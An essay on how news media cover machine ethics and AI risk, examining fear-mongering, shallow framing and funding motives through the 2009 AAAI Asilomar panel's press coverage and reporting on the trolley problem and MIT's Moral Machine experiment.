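# Popular media coverage of machine ethics and AI risk: alarm, shallowness and the question of funding

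## How worries about AI become news

Machine ethics is the study of which moral principles machines should act on and how to make them do so. For example, if a home-care robot reminds an elderly woman to take her medicine and she refuses, it must either accept her decision or alert her doctor. Somebody has to work out beforehand when her health outweighs her right to decide. AI risk is a broader subject that covers the possible harms of artificial intelligence (AI), from biased decisions and lost jobs to loss of human control. In NC State's *Talking About How We Talk About the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Allen Coin, who has studied press coverage of AI ethics, gives the example of a company that screens job applicants with software that looks for people like those it hired before. If the company's managers used to favour men, the software may favour men too.

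Few people read research on either subject, so most of what the public knows comes through journalists. Coin's co-author Leila Ouchchy points out in the same interview that coverage can affect the kinds of AI that companies build and how governments regulate them. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) credits the news with a key role in exposing the risks of AI systems.

Critics make three charges against this coverage. The first is fear-mongering, meaning that journalists, or the people they quote, present the dangers as greater or nearer than the evidence supports. The second is that stories are shallow, raising serious questions without answering them and often without explaining how anyone would look for answers. The third is that researchers and companies seed worries about AI to win or keep funding. Seeding means giving journalists a story, a quotation, early access or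 money to get coverage.

Each charge can be true while the others are false. A company could give a reporter an alarming test result to impress investors, and the result could still be accurate and the article thorough. A reporter who has never met anyone from an AI company can frighten readers for no good reason. Shallow articles are often cheerful. Rasmus Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* contrasts technologists' complaints about "relentlessly negative coverage" and killer robots with research on the coverage itself, most of which finds that it follows industry sources and is generally positive. Both complaints may be fair, since a few frightening stories are easier to remember than many stories about product launches.

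### Frames and genres

A frame is the angle a story takes on its subject. In the usual definition, by the communication scholar Robert Entman, a writer frames a subject by picking out certain parts of it and giving them prominence. Doing so promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the passage.

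One reporter may cover the hiring software as a case of discrimination, in which the company is at fault and the remedy is an audit or a lawsuit. A business reporter may describe a flaw in a promising product that the next version will fix. A third may treat the software as an early sign that machines are taking decisions out of human hands. In that story, one firm's hiring records hardly matter, and the remedy might be to slow AI development everywhere. All three reporters can get every fact right, so checking facts is not enough to settle a charge of fear-mongering.

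Reporters can also frame a story around an assumption they never argue for. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in an American, a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper between 2020 and 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that journalists treated AI's impact as unavoidable and only its course as uncertain, often comparing it to nuclear weapons. Magalhães argues that this served the large technology companies because it left little space for people who want to resist the technology.

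Some of a news story's framing comes from its genre, a recurring form of story with its own conventions. What makes a good story differs from one genre to another.

A news report on a conference needs experts, a date and a striking topic. The most startling item on the programme makes the best opening, even if the participants thought it unlikely or spent little time on it. Coverage also depends on whose conference the reporter attends. *From Hype to Reality* (Fermiano and Goerg, 2025), a study for the Pulitzer Center, quotes an expert who says that a legal scholar with something to say about AI will be talking to peers and students, "because the journalist is already in the company's conference."

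Some feature articles present readers with a hard choice, such as whether a driverless car's software should hit a child or an adult when the brakes have failed and it can't avoid both. These articles work best when readers disagree about the answer.

News coverage of an open letter is largely about who signed it, so the story depends on famous names and one strong sentence. The signatories of a 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause in AI development. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, complain that the coverage dwelt on alarming visions of a distant future and overshadowed documented harms such as racism and the exploitation of workers.

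Product announcements are a main source of news about AI. The company chooses the date and supplies the wording, and the newsroom benefits from publishing quickly. Nielsen cites a 2018 study of the British press in which nearly 60% of articles about AI were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the journalism professor Marisa Porto says the coverage lacks later reporting on whether the product worked and whether anybody adopted it.

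Other stories come from test results. A laboratory or company publishes what an AI system did in testing, and the oddest behaviour makes the headline. Journalists tend to put how often it happened and what the testers did to provoke it lower in the article, since both take longer to explain.

An insider interview features someone who works at an AI company or has just left one. Readers hear a strong belief from a person well placed to hold it, but they can rarely check it because the evidence stays inside the company. One of the experts Fermiano and Goerg interviewed said such pronouncements make a lot of ripples, like a big rock thrown into a lake, and are "easy to report."

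In sponsored reporting, a donor pays for a journalist's time, so a subject the donor cares about gets more sustained attention than a daily newsroom can usually give it. The Tarbell Fellowship, as *The Case for Journalism on AI* describes it, offers training, a $50,000 stipend and a nine-month placement at an outlet such as *TIME*, *The Guardian* or Bloomberg. Such funding may well make coverage less shallow. It is also seeding, in the sense that the money is given to bring coverage about, whatever one thinks of the donor's aims.

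### Why a story ends on a question

Many articles about AI raise a question, such as whether people can trust a system or who will control it, and go no further. The easiest way to see why is to follow a story through a newsroom.

Worries about AI become news under deadline pressure. Porto told Straight Arrow News that newsrooms cannot keep up with the pace of releases, and that even a day's delay can hurt a story. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) describes hurried reporters relying on material from public relations agencies and repeating its claims. Many reporters also lack the background to cover AI in more depth. In 2024 Fermiano and Goerg surveyed 90 journalists in 32 countries about the barriers to in-depth reporting on AI in their regions. Some 53% named a lack of training, and 51% a lack of understanding of basic AI concepts. Two thirds found the coverage insufficiently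 deep, but that figure includes the 29% who called it "somewhat in-depth", and half of the sample had never written a story about AI.

Reporters short of time need sources who are easy to reach and quotable. In *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020), a study of how specialists in human-computer interaction deal with the press, one researcher described talking for 30 to 45 minutes and then seeing a one-sentence summary. Summaries that short seldom include the researcher's reservations. Others had met reporters who had already decided on the story and wanted an anecdote to fit it.

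Reporters often quote the same few people. Dandurand and colleagues counted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's name nearly 500 times in 344 Canadian articles, and a journalist told them there was "only room for so much depth about technical issues". In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from early 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. The people who know most about whether a company's system is safe work for that company, and outsiders can rarely verify what they say because the company treats how the system works as a trade secret.

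When two experts disagree, reporters have an old habit of printing both views and stopping there, which the press critic Jay Rosen calls "he said, she said" journalism. In PressThink's *He Said, She Said Journalism* (2009), he defines it as a story about a public dispute that makes no real attempt to assess the clashing claims. The full definition, which *The balancing act* reprints, adds that "The means for assessment do exist", but the reporter declines to use them. Rosen writes in PressThink's *When quoting both sides and leaving it there is the riskier call* that reporters who never decide who is right feel safe from being wrong and from accusations of bias, though he thinks that safety is increasingly an illusion. Fermiano and Goerg's experts recognise the pattern in AI coverage, where a critic and an enthusiast end up debating "yes or no to AI" and nobody discusses the trade-offs.

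There is some evidence that reporting a dispute without settling it harms readers. Ohio State University's *Passive news reports* describes an experiment in which some people read an article that settled who was right in a dispute over health care, and others read one that did not. Among readers interested in the issue, those who read the unresolved article were less confident afterward that they could find the truth in politics. The experiment used one story on a topic far from AI, so it gives only weak reason to suspect that AI coverage has the same effect.

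At traditional newspapers, according to the National Association of Science Writers' *Science Writers and Headlines*, a separate headline writer composes the headline to fit the page, and the reporter has no part in it. At NPR, the American public broadcaster, reporters and editors usually write headlines together, and some are phrased as questions (NPR, 2025). Whether readers can blame the reporter for a frightening headline therefore depends on the newsroom.

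All of these causes lie in how newsrooms work, and a better-run or better-funded newsroom could fix them. But some questions have no agreed answer, which is not the journalist's fault. In the case of the car without brakes, someone who judges actions purely by their consequences will choose the option that does less total harm, while someone who believes in rights may refuse to sacrifice a bystander whatever the totals are, and philosophers have not settled the disagreement. Whether AI will one day escape human control is also unsettled, but because it is a forecast that nobody can yet check. Rosen's condition gives a usable test, which is whether the means of finding an answer existed when the reporter wrote. If they did not, it is accurate to end the article on a question.

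Machine ethics has both open questions and questions with agreed answers. In the 2000s, researchers studied a dilemma with 18 possible cases, in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. A program derived a rule from four cases on which ethicists agreed: challenge the decision if it is not fully free and accepting it would do any harm or forfeit a large benefit. The rule gave the agreed answer in the other 14 cases, and the researchers then used it in a prototype that reminded elderly patients to take their medicine. An article about the prototype that ended by asking who can say what is right would omit the rule's match with the agreed answers.

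A journalist can explain the arguments about a question even when it has no settled answer. But the NC State researchers found little discussion of ethical frameworks in the articles they studied, and one of the most commonly cited "frameworks" was Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction.

### Money in both directions

Publicised worry about AI may attract money. If donors come to fear an AI disaster, researchers who study how to prevent one have a stronger case for grants. AI companies can profit too, because a product that might endanger the world sounds powerful. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* argues that talk of society-wide risks makes the technology seem full of potential and suggests that its makers must keep control of it for everyone's safety. Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts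 a technology's advertised power and so helps to advertise it.

Worry may also discourage investment in AI. The same Gizmodo article quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who complained that when "90% of the messaging" is about the end of the world, it scares people away from investing in safer and more useful AI. He made the point more mildly in March 2026, when Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) quoted him as saying "Warning is good, scaring is less good". Nvidia sells the chips that such investment pays for, so Huang has a financial interest in making this complaint. Still, the concern has some basis. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) argues that media portrayals of AI affect both research and its funding, and researchers use the term "AI winter" for a period when disappointment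 or bad publicity leads funders to cut support.

Researchers who fear funding cuts have a reason to raise worries about AI. If they name a danger early and show that they are working on safeguards, they may keep both the public's trust and their budgets. Early advocates of machine ethics made much the same argument in print, writing that society's willingness to allow autonomous machines might depend on safeguards, and that research might keep its support if the public were convinced that ethical machines were possible. Their argument shows that the motive is real, though they made it openly and plainly believed in the work.

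If fear of AI can both attract money and drive it away, a determined critic will find a financial motive behind any statement about AI, whether alarming or soothing. An accusation of financial motive is specific only when the critic says who paid or profited, and when.

Commentators disagree about whether AI executives believe their own warnings. In The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026), the writer Jasmine Sun discusses a prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that half of white-collar jobs will disappear by 2030. Sun insists that "he believes that" and is not making it up as marketing. The writer Ed Zitron replies that AI companies are "actively incentivized to mislead you." Both could be right, since people can believe a warning and profit from it. Outsiders have little chance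 of establishing what an executive believes, but a much better chance of finding out who released a document, what was in it and where money went afterwards.

That suggests four questions to ask of any particular story:

1. Who started it? A reporter may have gone looking, or a company, a campaign group or a researcher may have supplied the material.
2. What was the underlying document or event? Comparing it with the coverage is the most direct way to test for fear-mongering.
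3. What did the coverage leave unanswered, and could a reporter have answered it at the time?
4. Who gained or lost money? A gain after publication does not prove a motive, but a seeding charge with no gain, no loss and no prospect of either has little to stand on. Journalists themselves have often skipped this question. Dandurand and colleagues found that Canada's established news outlets paid little attention to government funding of AI research, in a country that had committed more than $1 billion of public money to AI.

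## The 2009 Asilomar panel and the headline it produced

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel to consider how AI might change society in the long run. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden. Most were well-known AI researchers. Wallach and Allen (2009), who had a book on machine ethics out that year, pointed out in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that no one on the panel belonged to the machine ethics community.

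The members formed three focus groups. David McAllester's group dealt with the pace of AI research, public concerns and the control of AI systems. Milind Tambe's group dealt with disruptive advances and when they might come, and David Waltz's group dealt with ethics and law. After months of phone calls and emails, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast.

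The meeting was private, but the members soon talked about it in public. According to the programme of IJCAI (2009), a large AI conference in Pasadena, eight of them were to present highlights on 15 July. John Markoff's article, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), appeared in The New York Times ten days later. Markoff relied partly on interviews and could not have checked his story against the panel's interim report, which the chairs did not publish until August. The report still shows what the panel thought important. A second article, which *New Scientist* published two days after Markoff's, shows what a reporter could have found out in July.

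### What the panel concluded

McAllester's group looked at the fears and hopes that people outside the field had about AI. One was the "intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. He argued that if a machine could design a machine better than itself, the new machine could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The writer Vernor Vinge later popularised the name "Singularity" for the upheaval that would follow.

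Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The panel still wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could work out how likely one was. The group also suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It wanted to teach people about AI's promise and draw their attention to problems they could act on now.

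The report describes several such problems. People need to be able to take over smoothly from an automated system, and a system should explain its reasoning and how certain its conclusions are. Criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that studies a person for a long time and then acts in secret. The chairs knew of no such case but wanted defensive research to start before one occurred.

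Waltz's group asked who is liable when a system that makes its own decisions causes harm that nobody foresaw. Its examples of high-stakes decisions were medical treatment and weapons targeting. It also discussed machines that appear to care about people but feel nothing, and it recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

The report offers almost no argument for its central judgment. Horvitz and Selman mention that AI researchers found their own progress somewhat disappointing, but they give no probabilities or dates. They wanted the public to hear why scientists were comfortable, yet they never set out the reasons. The 2012 reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* still describes the panel's final report as not yet issued. In a commentary printed with the reprint, Itamar Arel attributes the panel's caution to frustration at the lack of a breakthrough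 and warns that dismissing human-level AI could be a historic mistake.

*Smart machines*, the *New Scientist* article (Campbell, 2009), has more detail on this point than the report. According to Campbell, the panel members all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, and their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most doubted that an intelligence explosion would come in the foreseeable future, because no existing project looked likely to produce a system that could improve itself.

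At least one member disagreed. McAllester, who chaired the group that dealt with these fears, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that computers could outthink humans within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually (Fortnow, 2009, *The Singularity*). The interim report does not describe how far apart the members' views were.

### What the New York Times made of it

Markoff opens with a robot that can find an electrical outlet and recharge itself, computer viruses "that no one can stop", and Predator drones that come close to killing on their own. He then introduces a group of scientists who are "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and are debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. The caption under a photograph of the robot reads "Servant now, master later?"

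According to the headline, scientists worry that machines may outsmart people, but the panel's chairs wrote of scientists' "overall comfort" on that question. In his fifth paragraph, Markoff writes that the scientists agreed that anything like Hal, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a long way off. Only in the sixth does he report that they "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences". The next sentence begins with "But" and turns to robots that can kill autonomously, which the scientists agreed were already here or would be soon.

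People who read the whole article could get a fair idea of the panel. *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) concluded that the members had focused on near-term problems and that the conference didn't sound "terribly interesting". When AAAI posted a description of the panel's mission on its website in August, the blogger was surprised to find it more ambitious than Markoff's article had suggested. Fortnow, who knew several of the members, thought the article read a bit like bad science fiction.

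The article departs most from the report on loss of human control, which Markoff makes the subject of his second paragraph without mentioning that the panel doubted it would happen on a large scale. He may not have known about this doubt, since Campbell doesn't mention it either. The proposed limits on research are not in the report, but they had some basis. The panel's terms of reference included considering guidelines for research, and Markoff, apparently paraphrasing Horvitz, writes that some work might have to take place in a high-security laboratory.

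Weapons are far more prominent in the newspaper than in the report, which mentions them once, as an example. Markoff also writes that the scientists saw a "legitimate concern" that technology would destroy a widening range of jobs, and he lists self-driving cars and software assistants among the possible threats. Horvitz and Selman don't discuss unemployment in the report.

Some of the science fiction came from the panel itself. Markoff wrote in a comment on the blogger's post that he had learned the history of the singularity from his interview with Horvitz. AAAI's terms of reference mention Good, Vinge, Asimov's laws and films about machines that escape control. Horvitz also gave the article its most colourful quotation, comparing some technologists' ideas to the Rapture, the belief among some Christians that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. AAAI still links to the article from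 its page about the panel.

Markoff may well have had no part in the headline, since newspapers usually have someone other than the reporter write it. He also wrote a much calmer story, *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015).

The charge of fear-mongering therefore fits the headline, the caption and the opening much better than the body of the article. The charge of shallowness is stronger, because Markoff doesn't say why the researchers discounted superintelligence or whether any of them disagreed. *New Scientist* answered the first question that same week, and Fortnow answered much of the second by talking to one panel member.

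### How the story changed as others retold it

Many people read a shortened version of the story, usually with the end cut off. KDnuggets, a newsletter about data mining, reprinted only the first four paragraphs of Markoff's article, omitting the panel's doubts, which appeared in the sixth. Cayman News Service's *Could machines outsmart us?* (2009) stopped after the third paragraph and linked to the rest. The website of Ray Kurzweil, the best-known optimist about the singularity, reduced the New York Times story to the sentence about alarmed scientists and limits on research.

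*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, Strudelkugel's summary on the technology forum Slashdot, combined that sentence with Horvitz's remark about the Rapture. The story drew 652 comments there. In the newspaper, the remark follows a passage on Kurzweil and other believers in ultrasmart machines, so it is fairly clear whom Horvitz means, but the Slashdot summary leaves that passage out. By contrast, a syndicated version of the article, *Relying on technology may lead to dire results or danger, say scientists* (2009), keeps the panel's doubts at about half the original length, under a headline at least as gloomy.

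Other outlets rewrote the story. Popular Science's *At Secret Conference, Scientists Consider the Possible Rise of Autonomous Killer Robots* (2009) opens by joking that a "robot-led holocaust may happen any day now" and calls this the apparent finding of a "secret conference". Its only stated source is The New York Times, where Markoff had written that the meeting took place "in private". The magazine also says the panel discussed robots' effect on the planet, and supports this with an old quotation about nanotechnology from Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy. Joy was not on the panel, and Markoff mentions him only as a scientist who finds the singularity plausible and unnerving.

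In Britain, Arlidge (2009) wrote in the Times Online story *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots* that scientists feared the nightmares of the *Terminator* films could come true. Further down, Arlidge reported that the same scientists dismissed fears about the singularity as "fanciful", which largely undermines the headline. PTI's *Revolt by killer robots worries scientists* repeated the story for Indian readers and opened with the nightmare scenario.

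Arlidge reported one possibility as a fact. Campbell had written that identity thieves "might feasibly" plant a virus on a smartphone that would read its owner's messages and then impersonate the owner. Mitchell told *New Scientist* that if researchers could build such a thing, so could organised crime. Arlidge wrote that new AI viruses "are helping criminals to steal people's identities". Yet Horvitz and Selman wrote that same month that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet used AI in this way. This error is more serious than a lurid headline, because readers had no reason to discount it.

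Arlidge also quoted two British professors who were not on the panel, Alan Winfield and Noel Sharkey. Sharkey was campaigning against military robots, and he told Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) that the use of unmanned vehicles to kill had led him to seek media attention. Some of the alarm in the British coverage thus came from a scientist who meant to raise it, and his stated reason had nothing to do with money.

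### Why Asilomar

The panel's meeting place invited comparison with a 1975 conference, also held at Asilomar. Biologists had by then learned to combine genetic material from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and had halted certain experiments because they worried about biological hazards. More than 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers met to discuss the dangers, and the conference led to safety guidelines that allowed the research to continue.

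The 1975 meeting is an attractive precedent for a field worried about its public image, because the researchers raised the alarm themselves and then went back to work. Paul Berg, who organised the meeting, said in Markoff's article that scientists should talk to the public early, before the two sides become entrenched as they had over genetically modified food.

Horvitz and Selman play down the comparison with the biologists' 1975 meeting. They write that they picked Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They admit the choice was partly symbolic, since they shared the biologists' sense of social responsibility and hoped to write a report as short and readable as the one from 1975. But they point out that the biologists had faced an urgent problem in the middle of a moratorium, while AI had made steady and rather slow progress. The chairs published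 this after newspapers had made the comparison, and they may have been trying to temper it.

In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman describes the meeting as "modeled after" the one in 1975, but adds that biologists could physically contain a dangerous experiment. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, he says, but they would find it much harder to restrict the underlying techniques, such as face recognition, which have many other uses.

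### What bad publicity could cost

AI researchers had lost their funding before. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university research, worried that AI researchers were not delivering what they had promised. Meanwhile, research groups at Edinburgh and Sussex were asking for money to buy expensive American computers. The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill set out to describe how the field looked to "a lay person after two months" of reading and talking to researchers.

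Lighthill found that computers had been useful in factory automation and in the study of the brain. He thought work to build intelligent robots had achieved little, and he doubted that AI was a valid field of research. Donald Michie, who had founded much of the Edinburgh work, complained for years that Lighthill was unqualified and had been too hasty. Michie's colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill.

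The report came out in 1973, and funding for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly", according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025). This was Britain's AI winter, though it is less certain how much Lighthill's report caused it. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered the supposedly independent report from the start, so the council may already have been looking for a reason to spend less.

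Publicity did some of the damage in the Lighthill affair. A history that Agar quotes lists a "surfeit of publicity" among the reasons other Edinburgh departments were hostile to the AI researchers. But the affair is weak evidence that frightening stories cost researchers money, because the council was disappointed in AI rather than afraid of it. The connection is indirect. A headline about machines outsmarting people suggests that such machines are close, and when they fail to appear, the public may blame researchers for a promise they never made. The investor Chris Dixon, quoted in Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference*, said that the AI researchers he knew were "embarrassed by the lack of progress" and not very worried.

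Berg chose genetically modified food, which is a better example of fear harming a technology. People warned again that alarm could cause a new AI winter when the open letters of 2015 and 2023 appeared.

### Self-protection or sincere advice

The accusation about money appeared within a day of Markoff's story. In *How would it be, for example, to relate to a machine* (2009), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, one reader complained of "fear-mongering language" and another called the whole thing a play for more grant money from the National Science Foundation. The second reader named no grant. The theory also fits the panel badly, because researchers who wanted to profit from fear would hardly recommend telling the public that the frightening outcomes were unlikely.

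A more plausible suspicion is that the panel wanted to calm people down before they demanded limits on AI or cuts to its funding. The members' own words give this some support. Horvitz told Markoff that sooner or later "we would have to make some sort of statement", because so many people were worried about intelligent machines. The chairs write that some members saw a "perception of urgency by non-experts" as the background to the study, and they mention a book and a forthcoming film about the singularity. They plan to reassure people about the dangers of AI and educate them about its promise. They also call for investment in privacy, security and cooperation between people and machines, and much of that money would presumably go to AI researchers.

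One would also expect all of this from scientists who sincerely thought the public was worrying about the wrong things. Horvitz and Selman never mention funding cuts or the threat of regulation. Several members said things in public that a group guarding its reputation would have kept quiet. Mitchell told *New Scientist* that researchers could probably build the identity-stealing virus themselves, and told Markoff that the meeting had made him want to speak out about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others collect.

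The panel openly tried to reassure people, and may have done so partly in its own interest. But Selman's later actions make it hard to believe that its scepticism was a pose. In his slides he recalls that the members found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist and saw no need for urgent action. Five years later, he writes, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. By then Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing in AI on an unprecedented scale, so the field had much more to lose from public alarm than in 2009. Yet Selman used the slides to argue for building safeguards into AI systems.

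## Driverless cars, the trolley problem and robot morality

Markoff's 2009 list of possible threats included self-driving cars. In 2015 reporters had a more specific worry about whom the cars would choose to kill. They took the question from the trolley problem, a puzzle in moral philosophy.

In the usual version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can pull a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people say they would pull the switch. Now suppose the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Most people refuse, although this would also kill one person and save five. Science Trends' *Moral Machine Experiment* traces the problem to the philosopher Philippa Foot, who presented it in 1967. Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the man on the bridge. Philosophers compare such cases to find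 the principle behind our different reactions, so it doesn't matter to them whether the cases ever happen.

The trolley problem matters more with a car. A person at the switch has seconds to decide, while a carmaker writes its instructions years ahead and puts them in every car it sells. Shelley (2016), in *Should your robot car kill you?*, adds that a self-driving car has no instinct for self-preservation, so programmers could make it react to a collision in almost any way. Journalists could therefore turn a puzzle about principles into a consumer question, asking readers whether they would buy a car that might kill them to save strangers. According to the security-law site Lawfare, the psychologist Gary Marcus had raised a similar case in *The New Yorker* several years before the 2015 headlines.

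### A car for other people

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) put the question to nearly 2,000 Americans in six online surveys for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published in 2016.

In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

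The researchers then asked people to imagine themselves in the car with a family member. Participants still leaned towards calling the sacrifice moral, but they didn't want to buy a car that would make it. On a scale up to 100, the median likelihood of buying was 19 for a car that minimised deaths and 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In a further survey, people divided 100 points among different kinds of software. A program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 as something to buy themselves.

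Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone might be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer is tempted to ride in one that doesn't. Governments often solve such problems with a law, as they do when they require vaccinations for schoolchildren. But a law might backfire here, because the median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 to 21 when participants imagined that the government had required it to minimise deaths. If driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers, a law that put buyers off could cause more deaths than it prevented.

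That argument depends on driverless cars being much safer, and the study relies on a forecast that they could eliminate "up to 90%" of accidents. The survey evidence is also weak. Participants earned 25 cents each for their opinions of a product none of them could buy, and the researchers warn that the gap may not last.

### A game that recruited its own players

In June 2016 Rahwan's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched the Moral Machine, a website where anyone could choose who should die in hypothetical driverless car accidents. Each session has 13 accidents. In a typical one, the brakes fail and the player chooses between two outcomes, such as killing three elderly pedestrians or swerving and killing the three people in the car. The characters include children, doctors, criminals, homeless people and pets. The researchers varied nine factors, including the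 number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They calculated how much each of the nine features changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over everything else in the scene. Age had one of the largest effects, with players sparing young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. Players also strongly preferred to save humans over animals and more lives over fewer, but only weakly preferred to save pedestrians over passengers.

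Countries fell into three groups: a Western one (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern one (Latin America, France and some places with French influence). The preference for the young was strongest in the Southern group and much weaker in the Eastern group than elsewhere. Southern players also favoured women and fit people more, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed the road illegally. Players from countries with greater income inequality showed a larger gap in how they treated rich and poor characters.

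The researchers needed a huge number of players because these features combine into about 26 million possible dilemmas, so they tried to make the site go viral. After each session, players saw which character they had spared most and how they compared with everyone else, and they could share the result with friends. The team also built sharing buttons for a Russian social network. The makers recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that the biggest surge came in October 2016, when Reddit users twice voted the site onto the front page. Other surges followed coverage in international news outlets and videos by livestreamers who played the game for their fans.

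The publicity therefore helped to produce the data, which brought more publicity. This is seeding, since the researchers built something to attract attention, but they did it openly and wanted answers more than money. In *Moral Machine*, Rahwan lists more than two dozen outlets that had covered the *Science* study. Edmond Awad, who helped build the site, presented it to science journalists at MIT in 2017. According to Knight Science Journalism (2017), he told them that experts say the cars "will be decreasing 90 percent of the accidents", without the "up to" of the earlier forecast.

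Players recruited this way were not selected to represent their countries. Awad and colleagues describe them as arguably close to the tech-savvy population that is interested in driverless cars, and tell policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. The headline of Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* overstates what such a sample can show.

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman supported Rahwan's work on the 2016 study, and the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund supported four of the Moral Machine's researchers. Neither paper lists a carmaker among its funders. The researchers also said they wanted the public to adopt a safer technology soon, and frightening people away from driverless cars would have worked against that goal.

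### What the features asked and answered

The most frightening headline, MIT Technology Review's *Why Self-Driving Cars Must Be Programmed to Kill* (2015), appeared on 22 October, before the researchers had finished their surveys. The article drew on a first draft of the paper. It says that carmakers must solve "an impossible ethical dilemma" before self-driving cars can become widespread. It describes a car that is heading for ten people but could hit a wall instead, killing its owner, and asks what the car should do.

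The article answers a different question, about what the public thinks. It accurately reports that people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers, as long as they are not the passengers themselves. But it says the car "cannot stop in time" without explaining how a cautious car got into that position, and it quotes no engineer, carmaker or regulator. Near the end, it mentions uncertainty and legal blame as issues for future research, then lists several of the researchers' own questions.

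The article also gives no idea of how rare such a crash would be. In their final version, Bonnefon and colleagues admit that the scenarios "appear unlikely", though they expect some to happen once millions of driverless cars are on the road. They also predict that such cases will get wide publicity and "a disproportionate weight" in decisions about the cars because of their emotional force, and the coverage of their own paper confirmed this.

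Other reporters were more careful. PBS's *Can Autonomous Cars Learn to be Moral?* says that these exact situations are unlikely, especially for cars that obey the law. When its reporter told Rahwan about squirming during the game, he replied that this was "exactly the intended purpose". In a report on the 2018 results, PBS asks whether the manufacturer should be held responsible if a self-driving bus kills a pedestrian, and notes that the study lacks voices from the developing world. Scientific American quotes Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, who objects that players suggested "some unethical actions such as prioritizing dogs over criminals". Science Trends, however, reverses a main result by saying that Eastern countries favour the young over the old more than Western ones do.

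These articles give readers something practical to think about, which fits the broader finding that coverage of AI ethics is practical but shallow. Reporters could have avoided some of the shallowness by asking an engineer about brakes and sensors and a lawyer about who pays after a crash under existing law, even though they couldn't have settled whether one life should be sacrificed to save ten.

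### Does the dilemma describe driving?

Engineers usually object that a car with enough time and control to pick its victims could have braked instead. If it is going too fast to stop, a sharp swerve may make it skid. Its sensors might not reliably detect that the shape ahead is a person, let alone a doctor. Awad and colleagues concede much of this. The Moral Machine assumes that the car can identify everyone with complete certainty and predict exactly who will die, and they call these assumptions "technologically unrealistic".

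In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues defend limiting the car's options to staying or swerving as a research method. They write that real cars will have many other options, but that realistic crashes would make it hard to separate the effects of different factors. Mind Matters (2020), a technology blog, quotes this defence and calls it a fallacy, because the difficulty of the real problem does not justify the fictional one. That is too harsh, because experiments in every science leave things out. Still, carmakers cannot use answers about a simplified car to decide what to do until someone shows that those answers apply to real cars.

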